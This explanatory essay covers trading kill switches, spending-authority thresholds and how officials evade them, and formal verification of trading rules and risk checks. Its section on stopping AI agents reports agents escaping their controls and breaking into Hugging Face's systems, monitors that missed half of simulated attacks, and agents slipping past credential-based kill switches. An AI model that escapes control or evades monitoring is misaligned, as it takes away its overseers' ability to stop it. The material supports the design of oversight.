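Soon after the SEC began to advocate kill switches, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported industry fears that they could backfire. The flash crash suggests how this could happen. If a large market maker stops, other firms find it harder to hedge, prices jump, and the jump may trigger those firms' own loss limits. Bats, an exchange operator, supported kill switches but worried that they could interrupt legitimate trading, according to Gulf News' *Kill switches proposed for trading exchanges*. FIA told the CFTC that kill switches were a last resort and "not a panacea", and preferred narrower pre-trade checks.

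The objection is most convincing for switches that respond to market prices, because one fall in prices can trigger many of them together. A switch that responds to a firm's own exposure is less likely to trip at the same time as others. Knight itself was the source of the disruption, so leaving it connected was unlikely to calm the market.

Better design can reduce the danger of stopping a system. Graduated warnings give a firm time to check whether its trading is legitimate, and stopping one algorithm does less harm than stopping the whole firm. ESMA likewise suggests gradual procedures for a switch that covers all of a firm's systems. Tests show whether the switch works under heavy load, and the European Commission requires firms to test their kill functionality and other controls every year with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

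It also helps to let many people stop a system but few restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original loss, whereas a mistaken stop usually means some missed trades. A firm that is losing business while it waits is a poor judge of whether the fault is fixed. An options exchange's rule in the Federal Register (2019) lets a member trigger the kill switch, but the member can't trade again until it has asked the exchange verbally and the exchange's staff have restored its access. The exchange also notifies the clearing member, which guarantees the member's trades.

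The Industry Working Group's proposal includes the same safeguard for restarts, but before trading is stopped, a firm that receives a warning may raise its own limit if it considers the trading justified. JPMorgan's managers raised limits in much the same way in 2012. Requiring someone outside the firm to approve increases during the day would prevent firms from doing this on their own, but it would also delay some legitimate trades.

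### Stopping AI agents

AI agents raise these questions again. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) doubted whether humans could review every agent action. Breeden noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. If it does, agents that respond in similar ways to the same event could make a market panic worse.

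The Bank of England is running experimental simulations of such herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need controls such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. This is still a research question, not a plan to introduce them. In January a parliamentary committee criticised British regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance, and in April the Bank and the FCA agreed to take steps, Computer Weekly reported.

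A price-based breaker would work the same way whether people or AI agents were selling. The operator of a switch aimed only at faulty AI models would need to know which orders came from them. EU rules require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, but those identifiers may not show that twenty firms' agents run on the same model.

AI companies are building their own ways to halt agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it wants shutdown for severe problems to become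 fully automatic.

Knight's router kept running while staff looked for the fault, so OpenAI's rule has the better default. But 30 minutes is a long time for a fast system. At its average rate, the router would have built up $4.4 billion of positions in that time.

The monitor also has to detect the problem. An exchange can calculate a firm's exposure from its trades, but deciding whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious takes judgement. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed.

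MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only for access that MuleSoft's software controls, so an agent with a password or an account elsewhere could keep acting there.

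## Delegated spending authority: approval thresholds, their theory and their evasion

A trading firm needs automatic checks because its programs send orders faster than anyone can read them. Ordinary purchases take days, so people can approve them. A board has no time to approve every box of pens, though, and most organisations let staff spend up to fixed amounts on their own authority. An *authority matrix* lists these amounts. A medium-sized company might use one like this:

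| Commitment | Team manager | Department head | Finance director | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase within the budget | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Any amount |
| Purchase outside the budget | None | $10,000 | $100,000 | Any amount |
| Contract longer than a year (total value) | None | $25,000 | $250,000 | Any amount |

For long contracts, the limits in the matrix apply to the total value. If they applied to each payment, a team manager with a $5,000 limit could sign a three-year service contract at $4,000 a month and commit the company to $144,000 without exceeding the limit.

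### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an engineer at this company wants a testing machine that costs $38,000. The engineer files a request with the price, the supplier and the reason. The finance team then checks the department's budget. The department has $60,000 left for the year but has ordered $15,000 of equipment it hasn't paid for, so only $45,000 is available. That covers the machine, so the team reserves $38,000 to keep anyone else from spending it. A pre-trade check counts open orders for the same reason.

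The price is above the team manager's limit and within the department head's, so the department head decides. This company also requires a second signature from the finance team on anything above $25,000. A purchasing officer then places the order. When the machine arrives, a warehouse clerk records the delivery. A payments clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and pays if all three match. Months later, an auditor checks a sample of the year's purchases.

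Auditors call this division of work *separation of duties*. If the engineer could approve the request, add a supplier to the company's records and release the payment, they could invent a supplier and collect the money. When different people do these jobs, the engineer needs an accomplice or must deceive several colleagues.

A second signature also catches mistakes, but perhaps fewer than one would expect. Two reviewers who each miss one bad request in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if they judge independently, but still one in ten if the second signs whatever the first has signed. Citigroup's traders learned to click through warnings that were usually unimportant, and a manager with 200 routine requests may approve them in much the same way.

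### Purchase cards and warrants in the US government

Since 1 October 2025, the US federal government's limit for a *micro-purchase* has been $15,000, up from $10,000, and its *simplified acquisition threshold* has been $350,000, up from $250,000, according to the Federal Register (2025). The micro-purchase limit was originally $2,500. Employees often make micro-purchases with a government purchase card. They don't need competing bids for these purchases if they consider the price reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

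For purchases between the two thresholds, officials can ask a few suppliers for informal quotations. Above the higher threshold, an official must write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, negotiate with the best-rated bidders and be ready for formal protests from the losers (Carril 2019, *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*), but standard commercial products qualify for simpler procedures at much higher values.

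These thresholds determine the procedure, but an official's personal authority comes from a *warrant*, a certificate that names a contracting officer and states the limits of what that officer may sign. Two officers in the same office can have different limits. Purchase cards have their own limits, which an agency can set below the micro-purchase threshold.

Light rules make sense for small purchases. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) made 11,153 card purchases worth $5.1 million in fiscal year 2024, according to the NARA Office of the Inspector General's *NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025). The average purchase was $457. Reviewing each one in advance, at a cost of $50 per review, would have added about 11% to the total.

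An agency can also keep a card's limit near zero until an employee needs to use it. The General Services Administration cut the limit on its employees' travel cards to $1 unless they have an approved travel authorisation, according to its Office of Inspector General. A thief or a careless employee can charge almost nothing to the card between trips.

Audits are supposed to catch misuse that spending limits don't prevent. Agencies that spend more than $10 million a year on purchase cards must report violations twice a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported none between October 2025 and March 2026, according to a July 2026 letter from its Office of Inspector General to the White House budget office. Such a report is reliable only if someone looked thoroughly for violations, and the Office of Inspector General had written in January that it audited neither purchase cards nor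 travel cards in fiscal year 2025, although the law requires periodic audits.

Changing a published limit also takes some work because copies of the old number remain in software and forms. Before the October 2025 increase, GSA told buyers to update their tools and templates and warned that some official web pages might show the old thresholds for a while.

### When an agent exceeds a private limit

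Suppose the company's department head signs a $200,000 order, four times the limit in the matrix. The company may still have to pay. Lawyers distinguish between *actual authority*, which is what the organisation has allowed the agent to do, and *apparent authority*, which is what an outsider can reasonably believe from the organisation's behaviour. If the company gave the department head a suitable title and had honoured similar orders before, the supplier had good reason to trust the signature. The company can discipline the department head, and perhaps recover the loss, but it can't escape the contract by citing a limit the supplier had never heard of.

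An English court applied this reasoning in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* in 1964. A director had hired architects for a property company. The board had never appointed him managing director, but it knew that he was acting as one and let him continue. The court made the company pay the architects because the board's own conduct had created the appearance of authority. The doctrine requires the appearance to come from the company, so a stranger who merely claims to represent a company can't bind it. Suppliers also can't rely on appearances if they know about a limit on the person's authority or have good reason to suspect one.

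The US government has much stronger protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local officials told an Idaho farmer that federal insurance would cover his whole wheat crop, but a published regulation excluded most of it because he had replanted the land. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay, since anyone who deals with the government must find out the limits of its agent's authority. Federal suppliers therefore have a reason to ask about a contracting officer's warrant.

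Under the government's rule, the outsider rather than the principal bears the cost when an agent exceeds its authority. A private organisation can partly achieve this by telling its suppliers that it pays only for orders with a valid order number. Without such notice, an internal limit restricts the agent but does not stop the organisation from owing money for orders above the limit. If a bank declines a company card payment above $5,000, for example, the company may still owe the money under the contract. The same could happen to a company that gives an AI system a purchasing account and puts the spending limit only in the system's instructions, where no supplier can see it.

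### The best cap in theory

Economists have studied when capping managers' spending is better than giving them a fixed budget for each purpose or trusting them completely. Bengt Holmström formulated the problem in the late 1970s. A principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and an agent, who knows more about the situation, picks one of them. The principal can't make the agent's pay depend on the choice, so it can influence the choice only through the permitted set.

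In the standard example, the right amount to spend is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose 1 represents $100,000. The manager knows θ but the board doesn't. The manager always wants to spend *b* more than the right amount, perhaps because a bigger project is more enjoyable to run. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, so an error of $20,000 is four times as bad as one of $10,000.

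With full discretion, the manager spends θ + *b* every time, and the board loses *b*². If the board fixes the amount in advance, it does best with 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a cap *c*, the manager spends θ + *b* when that is below the cap, and *c* otherwise. The board's expected loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

The first term covers the cases where the manager spends freely, and the second covers the cases where the cap binds. As the cap rises, the loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. At that cap, the loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

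| Manager's bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cap | Loss with a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, the cap is $80,000 and binds whenever the right amount is above $60,000. Across those cases the right amount averages $80,000, so the capped spending is correct on average. If the right amount is $70,000, the manager wants to spend $90,000, and the cap reduces the excess from $20,000 to $10,000. If the right amount is $95,000, the manager spends $15,000 too little, and the board has to accept this because it can't tell the two cases apart.

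A cap works best when the manager's bias towards overspending is mild. At a bias of 0.2, a cap reduces the loss by about a quarter compared with full discretion, which itself produces less than half the loss of a fixed amount. At 0.5 or above, the benefit of the manager's knowledge no longer outweighs the overspending, and the board should fix the amount.

Researchers later examined how far this result extends. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that it still holds if the bias varies somewhat with θ, but if the bias varies too much, the board may do better to permit only two amounts. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek considered more general preferences and probabilities and found that the best permitted set is a continuous range if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In *Relational Delegation* (2004), they had studied a principal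 who faces a series of agents over time and found that caps were still best when the bias was small.

The best rule changes if the manager has to do research to learn θ. Ball and Gao (2024) show that the board may then want to forbid a range of middling amounts as well as very high ones. A manager who hasn't done the research would prefer a middling amount, so forbidding those amounts gives the manager a reason to do it.

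### A known bias and a single decision

The board needs to know *b* to use the formula, but moderate errors don't matter much. If the true bias is 0.2 and the board sets the cap at 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8, its loss rises only from 0.029 to about 0.032 or 0.031. At 0.6 the loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap at all, so a board that greatly overestimates its managers' bias can set the cap too low to gain anything from it. The model also assumes that the bias is constant and that the manager dislikes large excesses. It therefore doesn't fit agents such as the traders with limited liability, who are indifferent to the size of a disaster.

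Splitting does more damage to the result, because the model has a single decision and the cap applies to all of it. If the company applies the $80,000 cap to each order, a manager who wants to spend $110,000 can place two orders of $55,000 each. A manager who can split orders freely spends θ + *b* as before, so the cap has no effect and the board's loss goes back to 0.040.

A person who splits an order has to do extra paperwork and leaves a trail of similar invoices, but an AI purchasing agent could place hundreds of small orders with almost no extra effort.

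### Clustering below the threshold

US rules forbid officials from splitting a requirement that exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold in order to use the simpler procedures. A cardholder could evade the micro-purchase threshold in the same way, by buying $27,000 of chairs in two purchases of $13,500. Suspected splits often lead to audits, according to Carril, who cites cases at the housing and veterans' departments. Auditors can search for purchases from one supplier within a few days that together exceed a threshold. They then have to find out whether the buyer knew about the whole need at the start, because an office that buys chairs in March and more in April for new hires has done nothing wrong.

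Economists look for evasion in government-wide contract data. If a threshold had no effect, the number of contracts should fall fairly smoothly as their value rises. A spike just below the threshold, called *bunching*, suggests that officials adjusted some contracts to stay under it. They might have split a larger purchase, bought less or recorded a low estimate. People's preference for round numbers may also explain some of the spike, so the best evidence comes from places where the threshold moved.

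The US raised its simplified acquisition threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. Carril examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 and found a spike in the number worth just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 after it. The year of the change had spikes just below both amounts.

Most of this bunching apparently did not come from splitting contracts. The spike looked almost the same among offices that had made only one contract with a given firm that year, and among offices that had bought a given product only once. If officials had mainly been splitting contracts, raising the threshold would also have reduced the number of contracts. Instead, it led to about 4,100 more a year, worth over $500 million. Officials had evidently been trimming some purchases to fit under the old threshold and giving up on others that weren't worth the paperwork.

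Carril's data exclude purchases of $5,000 or less, and the tests concern a threshold many times higher than the micro-purchase threshold, so the results don't show that splitting is rare on purchase cards.

Italian officials seem to have adjusted the estimated values of building projects to keep them below procurement thresholds. An engineer employed by the public body makes the estimate, and between 2000 and 2005 an estimate below €200,000 or €300,000 made it easier to invite chosen firms instead of holding an open auction. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) found 88% more contracts than expected just below the lower threshold and 124% more just below the higher one.

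The bunching came from bodies whose heads the central government appoints, such as ministries and the road authority. At those bodies the excess was 267% and 579%. Towns and provinces with elected leaders faced the same thresholds and showed no clear bunching. Coviello and colleagues suggest that elected officials had more to fear from a scandal. If that is right, how well a threshold works depends partly on what happens to people who get around it.

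The Czech Republic introduced procurement thresholds in July 2006. For construction, officials could invite five or more firms of their choice if they expected the work to cost less than 20 million koruna, about $1 million. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that contracts then clustered just below the new thresholds, though less for goods than for construction and services. They think this is because the value of goods is easier to check. A preliminary version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), put the increase in contracts in the narrow band just below the threshold at 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) report in *Discretion and political favoritism* that when the country changed its thresholds in 2012 and 2016, the clusters appeared at the new ones.

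Hungary made a similar change in 2011 for goods and services worth less than 25 million forints, about $90,000. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a new spike in contracts just below the threshold and a matching shortage just above it.

### Better and worse uses of discretion

People who evade a threshold may be stealing, or they may be trying to do their jobs. The four countries' results differ sharply:

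| Study | After the award | Price and choice of supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Carril, US | Delays 7% shorter, cost overruns 32% lower | Not measured |
| Coviello and colleagues, Italy, €200,000 threshold | Delays 15% shorter, cost overruns 17% lower | Discounts 4% larger, repeat winners 23% more common |
| Coviello and colleagues, Italy, €300,000 threshold | Delays 35% shorter, cost overruns 35% lower | Discounts 11% smaller, repeat winners 47% more common |
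| Palguta and Pertold, Czech Republic | Not measured | Firms with anonymous owners three times as likely to win |
| Szucs, Hungary | Not measured | Prices 6% to 8% higher, winners 10% to 12% less productive |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers could measure. The favourable findings are mostly about delays and overruns, while the unfavourable ones are about prices and which firms win. At Italy's higher threshold, officials got smaller discounts, but the work finished sooner and closer to the agreed price. An official could produce this result by hiring a reliable firm at a slightly higher price or by hiring a competent friend. Coviello and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit cases with or without bribes.

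The Czech result is harder to explain innocently. Anonymous owners held *bearer shares*, which belong to whoever has the certificates, so nobody could check whether an official was among them. Palguta and Pertold point out that hiding the owner's name doesn't improve the quality of a road. But they had no data on quality or delays, so they couldn't measure the total harm.

In Hungary, Szucs found that buyers gave up more contract value to stay under the threshold when a firm with political connections was among the bidders. The journal version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), again finds higher prices and less productive contractors. Comparing contracts just above and below the threshold would have exaggerated the effect on productivity. Winners below it were about 32% less productive, but much of that gap arose because buyers who would have chosen weak firms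 anyway were keener to avoid auctions.

The US and Italian results have a similar problem, since contracts below a threshold may simply be easier to carry out. Carril compared contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 before and after the threshold rose, and found the improvement in the range where the rules had changed. The improvement remained when Carril controlled for product and office. In Italy, a 2006 reform abolished the €300,000 threshold, which let Coviello and colleagues test the opposite change. After the reform, the appointed bodies stopped bunching there, used less discretion, and had longer delays, relative to the elected ones.

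Differences between institutions probably matter too. Coviello and colleagues think that discretion works better where officials are competent and closely watched. Studies within Italy also disagree. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018), by three of the same economists, found that in public works without signs of manipulation, discretion led to more repeat winners but no worse results. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues conclude that Italian officials use discretion too little, because its benefits outweigh a modest increase in corruption. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, found that when towns had more discretion between 2009 and 2013, contracts went more often to politically connected firms and to less productive ones, mainly at weaker agencies.

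Estimates of the best threshold are consistent with the theory that a smaller bias justifies a higher cap. Carril estimates that officials who share the government's aims handle more than 82% of US contracts, and that the full procedure costs about $12,800 per contract. On those figures, the best threshold is $345,000, more than twice the $150,000 in force at the end of the study. In Szucs's simulations for Hungary, the best threshold is roughly 6 million forints, about a quarter of the actual one.

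The US threshold is now $350,000, almost exactly Carril's figure, but the match is largely a coincidence. The *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* on the government's acquisition website lists the latest increase as an adjustment for inflation. Carril's figure comes from older data and would be higher in today's dollars. It also reflects only the government's interests.

### Limits on the total

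The usual remedy for splitting is a *cumulative limit*, which applies to everything a person or department has spent over some period. A new purchase of *q* passes if

*spent* + *reserved* + *q* ≤ *limit*.

A manager who is limited to $80,000 in total gains nothing from placing two orders.

A cumulative limit can prevent splitting and also leave the board with a smaller loss than a cap on single purchases. Suppose the manager in the model makes twelve purchases a year, each with its own right amount, and always wants to spend 0.2 too much. The right amounts will add up to about 6, because highs and lows tend to cancel. If the board sets a yearly budget of 6 and no other limit, the manager can't overspend on everything. The manager has no reason to favour one purchase over another, so the manager cuts each by the same amount. The board's average loss per purchase is then about 0.007, compared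 with 0.029 under the best cap on single purchases.

This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of a budget, because the manager would have to know all twelve needs in January to achieve it. A manager might spend too freely in spring and have nothing left for a necessary repair in November. A careful one may rush to spend what is left before it expires. Carril treats a high share of contracts signed in the last week of the fiscal year as a sign of poor quality, because earlier research had linked such contracts to waste.

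Limits that reset on a fixed date create another loophole. With a limit of $50,000 per calendar month, someone can spend $50,000 on 31 March and another $50,000 on 1 April. A rolling limit, which counts all spending in the previous 30 days, would block the second purchase. It would also spread out some of the year-end rush, but it requires a dated record of every purchase, not just a monthly total.

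Those records have to be complete and current. If card purchases reach the accounts a week late, a cardholder can exceed the limit many times before anyone notices. The organisation also needs to total spending across all payment methods, because a department with a card, an account at a wholesaler and an employee who claims expenses can buy the same chairs in three ways.

As with position limits, someone has to decide whose purchases to add together. If the limit applies to each cardholder, two colleagues can split an order to stay under it. If it applies to the department, one person's spending can block everybody else's, and managers will ask for a limit high enough to avoid this. Adding up purchases by supplier can reveal a split order, unless the supplier invoices through two companies. The organisation then has to know who owns both companies, and bearer shares like those in the Czech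 Republic would make that impossible.

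## Formal verification of trading rules and risk checks

Unlike spending limits, which depend on people to approve requests and keep records, a pre-trade check depends on software, which can have errors. Programmers usually look for errors by testing, but a check could pass a million test orders and still fail on a sequence of orders that nobody tried. *Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible sequence.

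Formal verification starts with a model, which is an exact description of the system, and a property the system should have. The aim is then to find either a proof that the model has the property or a *counterexample*, a specific case in which it doesn't. With a proof assistant such as Coq or Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof and the software checks each step. Other tools search for a proof or a counterexample automatically.

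### An order ranking that goes in a circle

In 2015 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to a $14 million settlement with the SEC over its US *dark pool*, a private trading venue that doesn't display orders before they trade. The SEC's complaints included orders priced in fractions of a cent and an undisclosed restriction on which orders could trade with each other. Later that year, *Case Study* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015) modelled the venue's rules from a description that UBS had filed with the SEC in June. Ignatovich and Passmore's company was promoting its verification tool, Imandra, and won a UBS competition with the analysis.

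The model took about 800 lines of code. In it, firm orders at the same price rank by time of arrival. The venue also accepted *conditional indications*, with which traders signal interest in a trade that they must confirm later. At the same price, these rank against each other by size, and against firm orders by time. Suppose three traders want to buy at the same price:

| Order | Type | Arrival | Shares |
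|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 10:01 | 1,000 |
| B | Conditional | 10:02 | 5,000 |
| C | Conditional | 10:00 | 2,000 |

Order A ranks above order B because A arrived earlier, B ranks above order C because B is larger, and C ranks above A because C arrived earlier. The ranking is circular, so no order comes first. It lacks *transitivity*, the property that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

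Sorting software relies on transitivity because it compares some pairs and infers the rest. If a rule ranks A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, a program that only compares neighbours would accept A, B, C as correctly sorted, but also B, C, A and C, A, B. Which trader came first could then depend on the list's order before sorting. Ignatovich and Passmore argue that such a flaw would be nearly impossible to find in records of past trades.

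In a version of the model that Imandra, as the company is now known, published online, the tool found a counterexample to transitivity in 0.042 seconds. It was unrealistic because it included a negative selling price in the wider market. After the modellers required positive prices and a few other sensible conditions, the tool found another in 0.028 seconds that had the same pattern as orders A, B and C.

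This result is about UBS's filing, and the software itself may have behaved differently. Ignatovich and Passmore call the filing ambiguous and did not consult UBS about it. The filing mentions ranking by size in a sentence about which traders are invited to confirm their interest. If UBS used that ranking only for invitations and a separate one for trades, there was no circle. The SEC's settlement also concerned other faults.

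Even if UBS had confirmed the model, someone would still have had to compare it with the working system. In *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, Passmore (2024) recommends using a verified model to generate tests for the live system and to audit its trading records.

### Comparing an exchange with a verified program

Such an audit is most useful if the rules allow only one correct result, because any difference is then an error in the exchange's software, its records or the auditor's understanding of the rules. Researchers have proved that the usual rules for matching buyers and sellers nearly meet this condition. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2019) gave the first Coq proofs, treating every order as an order for a single unit. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (Garg and Sarswat, 2022) then covered continuous trading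 with orders of any size.

One formal specification of an exchange requires three properties. After the exchange processes each new order, no buyer and seller who could trade with each other may be left waiting. Orders with better prices must fill first, and earlier orders must fill before later ones at the same price. The exchange must also not lose, invent or alter orders.

Suppose one buyer has bid for 100 shares at $10.02 and another has bid for 100 shares at $10.01. A seller then offers 150 shares at $10.01 or better. The exchange must match 100 shares with the first buyer and 50 with the second, whose bid for the other 50 stays open. If the exchange stopped after 100 shares, it would leave a buyer and a seller who could still trade. If it served the second buyer first, it would break the rule that the highest bid has priority. If it deleted the second buyer's bid for the remaining 50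 shares, its records would be wrong.

Garg and Sarswat proved that any two programs with these properties produce the same trades from the same orders. They also wrote a matching algorithm, proved that it has the properties, and used Coq to turn it into a working program. To check an exchange, they run this program on the exchange's record of orders and compare the results with its record of trades. When they tried this on real data for two stocks, all the trades matched for the first, which had about 16,000 instructions. For the second, which had about 15,000, they found a mismatch because an instruction to delete an order appeared before the order itself.

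The first version was too slow for the busiest markets. It kept waiting orders in a sorted list, and adding one could mean going through the whole list, so the time for *n* orders grew roughly with *n*². The faster version in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (Garg and Sarswat, 2024) stores orders in balanced trees, which cuts the time to roughly *n* log *n*. For two million random orders, the running time fell from 4 hours and 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The proof that both versions always produce the same trades was checked in Coq, but the argument about speed is an ordinary written proof.

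Garg and Sarswat found gaps in the guarantees of Coq's library for such trees. The library guaranteed that after a program added an order, the tree would contain the order's identification number, but not that the number would still belong to the same order, with the same price and quantity. They had to prove the missing guarantees themselves. Anyone who builds on verified software therefore needs to read exactly what its makers proved.

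Many exchanges open the day with an auction that collects orders and then matches them at one price. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, proved that the rules for these auctions determine how many shares each order trades, though not who trades with whom. They checked one day's auctions for 100 large stocks on an unnamed exchange, and their program reported violations in three.

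In each of the three cases, the exchange had left a sell order unfilled although its owner would have accepted any price. The raw data contained an update to each order with exactly the auction's price and time, which a trader could hardly have entered. Garg and colleagues suspect that the exchange's system created these updates under a rule they didn't know about. If so, the exchange's software was right and the checker's rules were incomplete.

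### Proving that a limit holds

A position limit determines much less about how a system should behave than an auction rule does. A gate that rejects every order never breaches the limit, so a useful specification also requires the gate to accept orders that fit within it. Proving that the limit holds is harder.

As before, *p* is the current position and *B* the total of open buy orders. With a limit of *L*, the gate should keep

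*p* + *B* ≤ *L*

true at all times. A statement that stays true after every event is an *invariant*. To prove it, one shows that it holds at the start, when *p* and *B* are both zero, and that no event can break it.

| Event | Change | Effect on *p* + *B* |
|---|---|---|
| The gate accepts an order to buy *q* shares | *B* rises by *q* | Rises by *q*, but the gate has checked that *p* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L* |
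| The exchange fills *f* shares of a buy order | *p* rises by *f* and *B* falls by *f* | No change |
| The exchange confirms that it has cancelled *r* shares | *B* falls by *r* | Falls by *r* |
| The program sells *f* shares | *p* falls by *f* | Falls by *f* |

Since *B* is never negative, the position itself can't exceed *L*. The proof for short positions is the mirror image.

In Lean, the second row takes one line:

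`theorem fill_ok (p B f L : Int) (h : p + B ≤ L) : (p + f) + (B - f) ≤ L := by omega`

`h` is the assumption that the invariant held before the fill. The inequality after it is the same invariant after the fill, and `omega` is a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The result covers all possible values of the four numbers, which testing could not do.

The proof also depends on the honest accounting that Garg and Sarswat require of exchanges. If the exchange filled 1,200 shares of an order for 1,000, *B* would become too low, and the position could exceed the limit while the sum stayed within it.

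It also covers only the events in the table. Exchanges sometimes cancel completed trades, as the New York Stock Exchange did after Knight's malfunction. Suppose a program with a limit of 10,000 shares holds 10,000, sells 1,000 and then buys 1,000. If the exchange then cancels the sale, the program holds 11,000 shares, and the gate had no order to reject. A firm could prevent this by waiting until a sale is final before buying replacement shares, but the program would then trade less.

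### The race to cancel

Suppose a badly designed gate stops counting an order as soon as the program asks to cancel it, instead of waiting for the exchange to confirm the cancellation. The limit is 10,000 shares. The program holds 6,000 and has an open order for 4,000 more.

| Step | Total counted by the gate | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| The program sends a request to cancel the open order | 6,000 | 6,000 |
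| The program sends a new order for 4,000, and the gate accepts it | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| The old order fills before the cancellation request arrives | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| The new order fills | 14,000 | 14,000 |

The gate detects the problem at the fourth step, when it may be too late to stop the new order. A correct gate would still count the old order at the third step and reject the new one.

A proof reveals this error only if the model includes the cancellation delay. If the model treats cancellation as instant, the old order can't fill after the request, and the faulty gate passes. Once the model allows a late fill, the proof fails, because the fill adds 4,000 shares to *p* with nothing left in *B* to subtract. The modeler therefore has to know how exchanges handle cancellations.

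The gate must also handle messages that arrive in the wrong order. Real records don't always follow the expected order, as the misplaced deletion that Garg and Sarswat found shows. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 shares fill and the exchange cancels the other 3,000, but the cancellation notice arrives first. If the gate removes the whole order from its total, it undercounts by 1,000 shares until it receives notice of the fill. It should subtract only the 3,000 shares that the exchange has confirmed as cancelled.

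AI agents that share a budget can cause a similar race if each checks the balance before the others have recorded their spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with a simple shared counter, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. They overspent in none when only one agent could use the counter at a time.

Khan also wrote a budget library in Rust, a programming language that can prevent two parts of a program from owning the same item. If a programmer gives part of a budget to a second agent and then tries to spend that part elsewhere, the program won't compile. An ordinary counter with a proper lock worked just as well in the tests, so the library's main benefit is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

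### A Lean gate for AI agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* proposes using Lean to check every trade an AI agent tries to make. Before trading begins, compliance staff write a policy in English. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for proving theorems, translates it into Lean. During trading, software intercepts each proposed trade and turns it into a mathematical statement that the trade complies with the policy. If Lean verifies a proof of the statement, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise the software blocks it and records the failure, and another AI model translates the error into plain English for auditors.

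The paper provides a design, a three-phase plan for introducing it, and links to code and a demonstration. It reports no measurements of its own, whether of speed, translation errors or wrongly blocked trades.

The claim that a check takes about five microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions. Those tests measured how long a model written in Lean took to evaluate sample requests. The proposed system would instead have to state a theorem about each new trade, find a proof and check it, which could take much longer.

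It is also more work than a numerical limit needs, since comparing 9,500 with 10,000 doesn't require a theorem prover. A firm could prove once that its gate handles all orders correctly, then run the gate as an ordinary program. Amazon uses Lean in roughly this way to prove general facts about Cedar, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that permits it.

The paper also asserts that the design satisfies the SEC's market access rule. It argues that a filter based on a language model would fail the requirement of "direct and exclusive control" because it sometimes makes mistakes. But that requirement is about who controls the checks, and a broker can have exclusive control of an unreliable filter. Predictable checks are still easier for a broker to test, and their decisions are easier to explain. The rule also requires sensible thresholds, annual reviews and a certificate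 from the chief executive, none of which Lean can supply.

The paper identifies translating policies from English into Lean as the design's main vulnerability. One of its sample policies forbids trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Suppose the firm starts the day with $100 million. If the limit applies to each trade, an agent could make 20 trades of $9 million and commit $180 million. If it applies to the day's total, the agent must stop at $10 million. Lean would accept either version because both are valid mathematics, and it cannot check which one the compliance officer meant.

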